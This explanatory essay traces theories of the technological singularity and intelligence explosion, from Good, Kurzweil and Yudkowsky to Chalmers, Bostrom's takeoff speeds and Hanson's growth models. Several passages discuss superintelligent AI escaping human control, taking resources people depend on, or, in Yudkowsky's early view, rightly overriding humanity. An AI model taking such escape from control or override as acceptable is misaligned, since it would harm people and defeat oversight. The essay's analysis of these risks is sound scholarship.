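Nothing about the curve makes a billion the natural threshold. If computing power doubles every year, a threshold of a million would put the singularity ten years earlier, and a trillion would put it ten years later. Kurzweil uses the same arithmetic to defend his dates, arguing that even a large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move them by only a few years. This makes his hardware dates fairly robust, but it doesn't establish which amount of hardware matters.

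In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that growth would stay finite and would look like a rupture only to people with our present intelligence. He also rejected Vinge's claim that we can know nothing of what follows. In the 1980s he had found it difficult to see past the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, but after thinking about it for twenty years he believed we could make meaningful statements about what comes after. But in BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he describes 2045 as the point where we no longer control AI, and explains "singularity" as something so far beyond our understanding that we can't imagine what will happen.

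The 2024 book keeps both dates, and Kurzweil has repeated them since. On a podcast in 2026, he said he still predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2029, according to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*. He expected 2026 to bring many things that would remind us of AGI without convincing us. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil* reports that by AGI he means expert ability across thousands of fields.

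### Why he expects people to keep up

Vinge saw enhancing people as one of several routes to superhuman intelligence, and the one he hoped for. Kurzweil thinks it will happen whichever machines come first. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that we would combine the knowledge, skills and quirks of our brains with the power of our computers. In an October 2025 lecture, described in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he said that in the 2030s molecule-sized robots would enter the brain through its capillaries and connect it to the cloud, which he compared to having a phone in your brain. By 2045, he said, people would have fully merged with AI and their intelligence would have grown a millionfold.

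According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, Kurzweil's 2024 book predicts that towards the end of this decade, software will use people's messages, photographs and videos to make increasingly realistic simulations of them. Kurzweil calls such a copy "You 2". Brain implants and nanorobots would follow in the 2030s, and extensive redesign of the body in the 2040s and 2050s.

Because Kurzweil thinks people will merge with machines, he doesn't expect superintelligence to leave humanity behind. If the machine part of each person's mind improves as fast as other machines do, people will keep up. He adds that machine intelligence would derive from human designs and still belong to human civilisation. He thinks superhuman minds would act as "transcendent servants" to people who refused enhancement, and that looking after them would take only a trivial part of those minds' power. He gives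 little reason to expect such kindness beyond the minds' reverence for their biological legacy.

Kurzweil expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and people to merge fully with them by 2045, so for up to sixteen years there could be machines at or above human level while most people had little or no enhancement. The merger also depends on nanorobots working inside the brain, and Linden thinks the spaces there are too small for them to move through.

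A mind that has grown a millionfold by merging with machines is almost entirely machine, which raises the question of whether it is still the same person. Kurzweil examined this in 2001 with two thought experiments. In the first, someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds a copy. The copy remembers being Ray, but the original is still there, so he concludes that the copy is somebody else. In the second, surgeons replace his neurons a few at a time, and after each operation he and his friends agree that he is still Ray. Yet the end result is the same as making the copy and destroying the original. He notes that the body constantly replaces its own particles, but leaves the puzzle open. In the 2005 book he suggests that people think of themselves as evolving patterns. His hope that we will become the superhuman minds depends on something like that answer, because otherwise gradual merging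 might slowly replace us.

### One smooth curve

Kurzweil's takeoff is slow, lasting sixteen years when measured from human-level AI in 2029 to the singularity in 2045. It is also worldwide, because many technologies advance together and speed one another up, and no single machine gets far ahead of the others.

Kurzweil includes an intelligence explosion in his forecast, but he treats it as a continuation of the existing trend. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, who improve their own minds. Once they think a million times faster, an hour would bring a century of progress. Yudkowsky objects that such minds would break the old trend. Kurzweil can answer that computers have long helped to design computers, so the data already include this feedback. But human engineers were still doing much of the work throughout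 the period the data cover, so we cannot infer from the trend how fast research would go without waiting for them.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, gave a similar account in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025. He wrote that the takeoff had started but that he expected the singularity to happen "bit by bit". Progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he said, "but it's one smooth curve". Any exponential curve looks this way from every point on it, which is also a reason not to single out a date such as 2045.

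Altman describes several ways in which progress in AI feeds further progress. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which he calls a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Profits pay for more data centres, and robots might eventually build other robots and the factories that make their chips. He also mentions people merging with machines, but this matters less to him than to Kurzweil. He thinks some people will probably choose to "plug in", while many will live much as before. He trusts society to adapt, provided that researchers first solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people really want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

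Altman is less convincing on why the change would feel gentle. He suggests that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even a month, but says only that the rate of progress would then be "quite different". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. A smooth rise in capability can also have abrupt consequences if a system suddenly becomes able to do something that nobody has prepared for. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Altman was looking past superintelligence and thinking about "the next thing" for the first time in more than a decade.

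## The intelligence explosion, from I. J. Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky

Kurzweil treats self-improving minds as the latest stage in a long trend of accelerating progress. An intelligence explosion would outpace that trend, because the designers would improve along with the things they design. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War, published the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). The argument that made the paper famous takes only a few sentences, and most of the paper is about the brain, since Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits.

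### Good's argument and its missing premise

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned as follows:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

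The second step of Good's argument follows from the definition, but the third follows only if the improvement repeats. Although Gizmodo calls the argument a "simple and elegant proof", Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left this repetition implicit. Each machine in the series must be able to design a noticeably better successor in a reasonable time.

That premise could be false even if every machine is a better designer than the one before. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers' best work by 10 per cent, its successor adds 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total improvement would always stay below 22 per cent. Princeton CITP gives computer chess as a real case of small returns, because playing strength rose in a roughly straight line for over thirty years while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially.

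John von Neumann had already argued, in work on self-reproducing machines that he began in the late 1940s, that there is a critical level of complexity below which each machine can build only something simpler than itself. Above that level, the process "can become explosive" because machines can build others with greater abilities than their own (quoted in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*). This argument is much closer to Good's idea than von Neumann's remark about a singularity, which Ulam recorded. But von Neumann couldn't define complexity precisely, so nobody could tell whether a given machine had crossed his threshold.

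Good's definition also compares the machine with any one person, but people design computers in large groups. A machine slightly better than the best engineer would not necessarily outperform the whole industry. Good wrote "far surpass", which may cover this, but then his argument begins only after the difficult part, building such a machine, is done.

He had sketched that earlier part in 1962. Creatures in human form had been evolving for only about a million years, so he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would cost many times more, but one like the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than one like an ordinary baby. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He offered no evidence for these cost estimates.

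In the 1965 paper, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge). He began the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building one early. But James Barrat reports in *Our Final Invention* (2013) that Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

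### Two years, one year, six months

Good gave no timetable, but Eliezer Yudkowsky supplied one in "Staring into the Singularity", which he wrote in 1996 at age seventeen. In a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) opens by asking what happens to the two-year doubling of computing speed once AIs do the research. He then restates the rule, saying that speed doubles every two years, then every two years of work, then every two subjective years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Papworth (2005) reproduces these lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

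Suppose the machines start at human speed. They need two calendar years to double it. They now think twice as fast, so they fit the next two years of work into one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

As with any doubling time that keeps halving, speed grows without limit as the fourth year ends.

The model reaches infinity at a finite date because it assumes that the calendar time for each round shrinks towards zero. Ord calls this the generation time, and he shows that if it has any fixed minimum, no improvement per round, however large, can make a model reach infinity at a finite date. If every new computer also required one month of factory work that faster thinking couldn't shorten, the intervals would approach one month instead of zero, and speed would never become infinite. The machines would still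 be about 4,000 times as fast as at the start after five years, and nearly 17 million times as fast after six. Removing the mathematical singularity from the model therefore does little to make the change manageable.

Yudkowsky's series also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much thought as the last, the extra work cancels the extra speed, and the doublings keep arriving every two years. If each takes 50% more thought than the last, the intervals are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years. The doublings therefore still converge on a finite date as long as their difficulty grows more slowly than the machines' speed.

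Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, had worked out a similar model a decade earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the research community stays the same size, and that a community twice as large would halve it twice as fast. (Ord credits him with the series 2, 1, 1/2, but these are different figures.) Let c be the size of the community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers:

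dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation describes how money buys researchers, and the second how researchers make computing cheaper. A is about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving when c = 1. Combining them gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² makes growth faster than exponential, and c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.6 years if annual spending would initially buy machines equal to the whole human research community. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth, 21.5. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from falling costs.

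Solomonoff estimated that computing power equal to 10,000 human brains would cost $100 million in 2025. If programs of human ability existed by then, the equations would reach infinity in about 2036 with spending of $10 million a year. He took this as a sign that the equations would fail before that point, but thought research capacity would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He saw the lack of a general theory of problem solving as the main bottleneck, and thought such a theory might be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away.

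The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a similar result in fewer steps. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, speed in the model becomes infinite at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) calculated when the singularity occurs for a quantity whose growth rate is proportional to the quantity raised to an exponent greater than 1. In his units, an exponent of 2 gives a singularity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 at time 10 and an exponent of 1.01 at time 100.

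*Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a thought experiment about Intel to explain why ordinary progress in chips had not already exploded. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers in 2008 sealed computers from 2018. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect Moore's law to run ten times as fast, with a doubling every 1.8 months, because the engineers would still think at human speed and faster tools would shorten only part of their work. On this view, the lack of an explosion so far is weak evidence against one later.

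### Seed AI and the singularity as a cause

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky moved the feedback from hardware to software. He divided the singularity into a slow phase, the "Horizon", and a sudden one, the "Transcend". The Horizon, which can last a generation, begins when the first mind that exceeds human ability in at least one area starts to complicate history. Progress accelerates, and societies come under severe strain and face the threat of a war fought with nanotechnology, which would be worse than nuclear annihilation.

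The Transcend begins with a "seed AI", a program that can rewrite itself and so become better at rewriting itself. Yudkowsky thought the enhanced minds of the Horizon would usually need less than a year to write one. The seed could be far less intelligent than a human at first. Once each improvement helped it make the next, the whole process might take a fraction of a second.

Zhang and colleagues credit Yudkowsky's work on seed AI with making recursive self-improvement a distinct idea. A program that tunes itself to play better chess may be no better at finding further improvements. A seed AI also has to get better at finding them.

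Yudkowsky thought the Transcend could be so short because it would happen in software. A program that edits its own code does not have to wait for a factory, so the month of manufacturing in the example above disappears. But it still has to test whether each change helped. If each test takes an hour, fifty tests in sequence take about two days, however quickly the program generates the changes. For the Transcend to take "a fraction of a second", the tests would also have to become almost instantaneous, and Yudkowsky gave no reason to expect this.

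The nearest example of a seed AI at the time was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering useful rules of thumb, including rules about how to find better rules. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have given a 5 per cent chance of a singularity when Lenat ran it. Solomonoff had reported in 1985 that EURISKO succeeded in several problem areas, but that Lenat could not get it to devise good rules for itself. EURISKO therefore failed at the step that distinguishes a seed AI from other programs.

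Yudkowsky wanted the Transcend to come soon. He thought a quick singularity through AI would avoid the dangers of a long Horizon, and his T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date rather than a prediction. He put his allegiance to the singularity above his allegiance to humanity because he thought moral questions had true answers, and superintelligent minds would be better than people at finding and acting on them. He believed that if these minds exterminated humanity, they would do so for reasons that people intelligent enough to understand them would accept. He therefore advised against building goals such as serving humans into an AI, because the words could take on other meanings, and against trying to control it with anything except truthful logic.

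He also wrote that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality was arbitrary and grounded in evolution instead of logic.

### How Yudkowsky came to fear the same event

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which originally aimed to bring about the singularity by building a seed AI. In a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008, he wrote that he then began to plan for the possibility that there was no objective morality for an AI to discover, at first only as a precaution. In that case somebody would have to give the AI worthwhile goals, and he found this much harder than he had expected.

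The precaution gradually undermined the original plan. Yudkowsky came to see intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards some outcomes rather than others, an ability that works equally well for any goal. A more intelligent system gets better at reaching its goal and has no reason to exchange it for a kinder one. In "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", he described realising that his earlier project could have destroyed the world if it had succeeded, and that nothing in nature would have prevented this. He has since asked readers to treat whatever he wrote up to 2001 as the work of a different person with the same name.

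The institute's purpose changed with him. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute later dropped "Singularity" from its name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Yudkowsky had considered human extinction from the start. In 1998 he wrote that he didn't know whether singularities improve mortal races or "disassemble us for spare atoms", but he trusted that a superintelligence that destroyed humanity would have a morally sufficient reason. Ten years later he no longer trusted this, and in a paper on AI and global risk he warned that an AI with no hatred of people might still have a use for the atoms in their bodies.

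By 2025 Yudkowsky considered disaster close to certain if anyone built superintelligence with anything like current methods. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that companies train modern AI systems without designing them in detail, so developers can't choose exactly what goals the systems will have. They argue that the resulting goals would differ from the intended ones, and that a superintelligence pursuing them would have both a reason and the ability to take the resources people depend on. They call for an international ban on building it.

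This reversal rests on a separate claim about goals, and adds no evidence that an intelligence explosion will happen or that it would be fast. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about seed AI and still think that training will produce machines with tolerable aims. A superintelligence that took fifty years to build could also be dangerous if its goals were badly chosen.

### Chalmers's argument

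The philosopher David Chalmers carefully analyzed the intelligence explosion in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters).
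2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ (soon after, absent defeaters).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ (soon after, absent defeaters).
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ (before too long, absent defeaters).

"Before long" and "before too long" mean within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. The argument could therefore be sound even if a takeoff lasted longer than most singularity writers expected.

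A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers mentions disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary industry, or people might decide that the result would be bad and forbid the research. He doesn't count a basic limit on intelligence as a defeater. If he counted every possible obstacle, he would be concluding only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it.

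Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so we should eventually be able to emulate it, and if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineering should be able to as well. For the second premise, he assumes that people will create AI by a method they can extend. Human reproduction creates intelligence but doesn't offer an obvious way to create greater intelligence, whereas people can usually improve a program or give a learning system more resources.

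The third premise contains Good's repeated step. It requires an assumption that Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can make a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 49 steps are enough to multiply intelligence by a hundred. The thesis rules out shrinking gains, such as 10, 5 and then 2.5 per cent, so most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

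The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published thirteen replies to Chalmers in its 2012 issue on the Singularity and more in a later issue. Daniel Dennett dismissed the singularity quickly and wrote mostly about Chalmers's views on consciousness. Other contributors addressed the premises.

In the later issue, Carl Shulman and Bostrom challenged the argument from evolution. Any creature that asks how hard it is to evolve intelligence must live on a planet where evolution succeeded, even if it failed on a trillion others. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. This weakens one reason for the first premise but doesn't affect the argument from brain emulation.

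The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the third premise, arguing that many problems are hard for any computer. Most computer scientists believe that for a large class of problems, the time needed to find an exact solution grows extremely fast as the problem gets larger, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. If designing minds is like this, a computer a thousand times faster might handle problems only slightly larger. But designers seldom need the best possible answer, and engineers already produce good chip layouts without solving such problems exactly, so we can't infer from the conjecture alone where improvement would stop.

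Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, questioned what "explode" would mean. If an entire society of simulated minds speeds up together with its surroundings, its members notice no change, while people outside see an explosion of activity that they can't follow. More computing may then produce more thinking without making the thinkers more intelligent. Hutter also considered whether intelligence might have an upper limit. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, argued that intelligence develops through interaction with the world, so a mind that only rewrites itself in isolation would lack what it needs to advance.

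These replies make the proportionality thesis look less secure, but none refutes it. Yudkowsky's Transcend requires much more than Chalmers's conclusion, which needs the thesis to hold only far enough to take machines well past human ability within decades.

### Bostrom and the speed of takeoff

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over how sudden and how concentrated such a change would be in a long online debate, later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Bostrom put the question of speed into a general formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

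rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It includes effort by the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so when recalcitrance is high, even a lot of effort produces little gain.

People supply nearly all the optimisation power at first. Bostrom calls the point at which the system begins to contribute most of it the "crossover". After that, every gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind the next gain. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, the result depends on recalcitrance:

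- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows by a fixed amount each year.
- If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential.
- If recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, growth depends on intelligence squared and the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. One missing insight might hold back a system that is otherwise ready. Developers might have far more computing power than the first successful program needs, so they could run it faster or make many copies. A program that learned to read well could take in much of what people have written. He added that a village idiot and Einstein may be close together on a scale that includes all possible minds, so an AI could pass through the human range quickly even at a steady pace.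 Good had made a similar assumption when he put the step from an ordinary baby to Newton at a small percentage of the cost.

The formula can't predict a date because neither quantity has an agreed unit. We usually learn how recalcitrant a system is by seeing how much it improves under a given effort, which is what the formula is supposed to predict. The formula is more useful for showing where people disagree. Two people may expect the same research effort from machines but disagree about how much harder each improvement becomes.

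Bostrom measured takeoff from roughly human-level machine intelligence to a system that far exceeds humanity's combined intellectual ability. He distinguished three speeds, mainly by what people could do in the time available.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try out responses, train experts and build new institutions |
| Moderate | Months or years | React, but with little time to analyse the situation or test a new approach |
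| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Very little, so the outcome would depend on earlier preparations |

The hard takeoff of less than 100 hours that Vinge described in 2005 is fast on Bostrom's scale, while Kurzweil's sixteen years fall between moderate and slow. Many later writers also use "fast" for a takeoff of a few months, which Bostrom would have called moderate. Bostrom thought a takeoff would probably be explosive if it happened at all, but he treated its speed as an open question and discussed what each possible speed would mean for control.

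The feedback loop in Bostrom's formula comes straight from Good and Yudkowsky, but the formula allows research to slow down or stop if recalcitrance rises or people withdraw their effort. In 1998, by contrast, Yudkowsky had written that the singularity "happens to everyone and it will happen to us", unless a species destroyed itself first. Bostrom also avoided the word "singularity", complaining that it had acquired an almost millenarian aura of technological utopia.

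Yudkowsky still thought that superintelligence could bring an extraordinarily good future, including much of what transhumanists had hoped for, but only if people first learned how to give it suitable goals. He no longer expected the intelligence explosion to produce those goals by itself. He also stopped treating the explosion as inevitable, since the ban that he and Soares proposed in 2025 would make sense only if people could still prevent it.

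## Gradual change: Max More, Robin Hanson and slow takeoff

Some of the first detailed arguments against a sudden singularity came from transhumanists who expected superhuman minds and looked forward to them. In the 1998 exchange on Vinge, Max More hoped to become a superintelligence himself, and Robin Hanson thought people would probably begin to upload and speed up their minds within a century, but neither believed this would transform the world in days.

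### More's surge

Max More thought Vinge's scenario assumed that superintelligence would quickly follow once machines reached human-level intelligence, and that the world would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. He pointed out that human-level minds already exist, and that human cognitive scientists have not raised their own intelligence. He saw no reason why machines of the same ability should do better. They might think faster, but people can already do a great deal of thinking by dividing a problem among many researchers. He expected the step to superintelligence to take years, decades or even centuries unless there were fundamentally better ideas about what intelligence is.

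This comparison overlooks that cognitive scientists can't edit or copy their own brains, whereas a programmer can change a program, test the result and run a thousand copies of whichever version works best. But More was right that building a human-level machine does not automatically provide the idea needed to surpass it.

Max More argued that even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, it would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. As an example, he noted that companies had used computers for decades but had seen clear gains in productivity only in the few years before he wrote, after they reorganised their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress would speed up more than people were used to but remain continuous.

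More allowed two exceptions. Physical change could come faster if advanced nanotechnology and robotics already existed. The pace would also depend on the number of superintelligences, since a few would make little difference but millions working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". The second condition may be easy to meet with software, because anyone with enough computers can copy one working program millions of times.

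Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, made a similar point in mathematical terms. He wrote that any singularity becomes non-singular once a "resistive term" is added to the equations, and that the real world always has one because nothing works perfectly.

Vinge spent most of his reply to More on the possibility that machines would never reach the human level, because software might not keep up with hardware. He said little about the speed of the transition beyond referring back to his analogy with evolution. He answered the objection about institutions more fully in his replies to other commentators. He told Benford that superhuman minds would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people left behind. In his reply to Sandberg, he predicted "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt it even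 where they had invested heavily in the old kind.

Vinge's answer would work for things such as software, which a company can replace overnight. It is weaker for power stations and factories, and weaker still where the delay comes from a law or a clinical trial. Vinge also assumed that the new infrastructure already existed, but people would first have to use the old infrastructure to build it.

### Hanson's objection from growth

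Hanson criticised the feedback loop itself. He asked readers to imagine an engineer who repeatedly makes herself 1 per cent more intelligent. If every improvement is equally hard, she makes each one a little faster than the last, and her intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. But engineers usually make the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder.

He gave several examples of people improving without any explosion. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually falls. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. For decades, computers had made engineers far more capable without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder too.

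Hanson also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence gives a one-time jump in output and does not imply faster growth afterwards. Suppose an economy grows by 4 per cent a year, and better thinking suddenly lets it produce 25 per cent more from the same resources. That puts it almost six years ahead, but the next year it grows by 4 per cent again unless something else has changed.

That is a good reply to anyone who infers a lasting acceleration from a single improvement, but Good argued that improvements would repeat. If each jump made the next one come sooner, a series of jumps would be accelerating growth. Hanson's examples suggest that rising difficulty has offset rising ability in the past. But human brains did part of the work in every example, so the examples don't establish that the same would happen when the designers are machines.

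In the September 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Hanson applied the same kind of test to Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant that computers improve faster as total brainpower grows, or only as the brainpower working on computers grows, but he thought neither version fitted the record. World population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware. If the computer industry doubled its research staff the following year, nobody would expect the doubling time to halve.

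Yudkowsky answered that the series was only an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. He defended the general conclusion by appealing to his own abilities, an argument Hanson had no way to check. He believed that with computing power equal to a human brain and a team on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Damien Sullivan added that chip designers were already using computers to design better computers. He could see why this loop would produce exponential growth, but not why it would produce an explosion.

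### A history of growth modes

Hanson nevertheless came to expect very rapid growth himself, for a different reason. In June 1998, he told the Extropians that the economy might switch within about fifty years to a new way of growing, with a doubling time of between one month and four years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). After revising his calculations, he admitted to the list that he was basically predicting a "singularity" (Hanson 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*).

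Hanson set out the full model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised May 2000). He used estimates of world output over two million years, most of them by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so De Long inferred it from population, assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson then treated history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before.

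To join two periods, he combined their outputs x and y in this formula:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The power a determines how abruptly the faster mode takes over. When a is 1, the two outputs add up. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's best fit gave 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, two modes that competed for the same land and labour. It gave 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other.

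| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When the mode became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times as fast |
| Next mode, if the pattern holds | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | perhaps around 2070 | about 140 to 250 times as fast |

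The last row is based on the assumption that the next change will resemble earlier ones. If it speeds up growth by the same factor as one of them did, the doubling time falls from 6.3 years to a couple of weeks. In Hanson's example, the change becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The date is much less certain than this example suggests. Hanson got dates from 1976 to 2120, depending on which feature of earlier modes he assumed would recur. He also tested the model by fitting it to data up to 1900 and using it to predict how much output would grow by 2000. It predicted growth by a factor of 22, but the actual factor was 37. A simpler version, a sum of four exponentials, predicted 35, but Hanson preferred the version in the table because its modes were easier to interpret.

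Hanson compared his growth-mode model with a hyperbola, a single curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for his model. But his model has eight adjustable numbers, so it should fit better than a simple curve. A contributor to *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, who had built his own model of long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight than verbal argument.

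Another problem is that the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the time given in the row for industry. Hanson explained that the economy was still halfway through a slow transition, in which case growth should have kept accelerating. But according to *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, world output took 15 years to double in the period ending in 1975, 20 years in the next, and more than 20 since 1995. The forecast of a doubling every two weeks therefore starts from a growth rate that the economy has been moving away from.

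Hanson's confidence in the forecast varied. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" such a change within a century. In the conclusion of the final version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), which *a note on historical economic growth* quotes, he wrote that it "could see" one. In the abstract he was more cautious still, describing the evidence as only weakly suggesting a new mode.

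### Why machine workers would change the growth rate

The growth modes don't show what would cause the next one, but Hanson proposed a cause in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He argued that a spectacular improvement in one part of the economy usually does little for the whole. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which made up less than 10 per cent of American output. But wages account for about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a cheap substitute for human labour would affect almost every part of the economy.

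He thought the likeliest substitute was a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a detailed scan. The original might cost many billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands. Hanson gave three reasons why an economy of such workers would grow much faster:

- A factory can make a machine worker far more quickly than people can raise and educate a child.
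- The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of adding workers would fall at that faster rate too.
- A larger and faster-growing computer industry would attract more research, which would make computers improve even faster.

This is consistent with his 1998 objection. Making existing workers better at their jobs raises output once, whereas building workers in factories removes a limit on growth, because the workforce can then expand as fast as the factories can. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people, so Hanson's forecast is of a singularity in his own economic sense, an overwhelming departure from past trends, without an intelligence explosion.

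In the article, Hanson predicts that output would double "in somewhere from a week to a month". His own figures give a slower result, since he divides a doubling time of 15 years by between 60 and 250, which gives between three weeks and three months. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he wrote, then within three years of a noticeable departure from normal growth the economy would begin to double every year, and it might grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

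Hanson therefore expects change to come from many people making many small improvements, with no single machine taking over. The resulting growth could still be much too fast for governments to keep up with. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's 2008 position as gradual, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. That describes the causes well but is misleading about the speed.

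### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these issues on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, and again at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Their main question was whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook everyone else combined, an event they called "foom".

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The company keeps the best versions for itself and uses them to make better ones. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success, and why anyone should find a story about a self-improving AI more believable.

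Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 his group had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson considered this close to ideal conditions for an UberTool. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed without becoming unusually productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much. He argued that good tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

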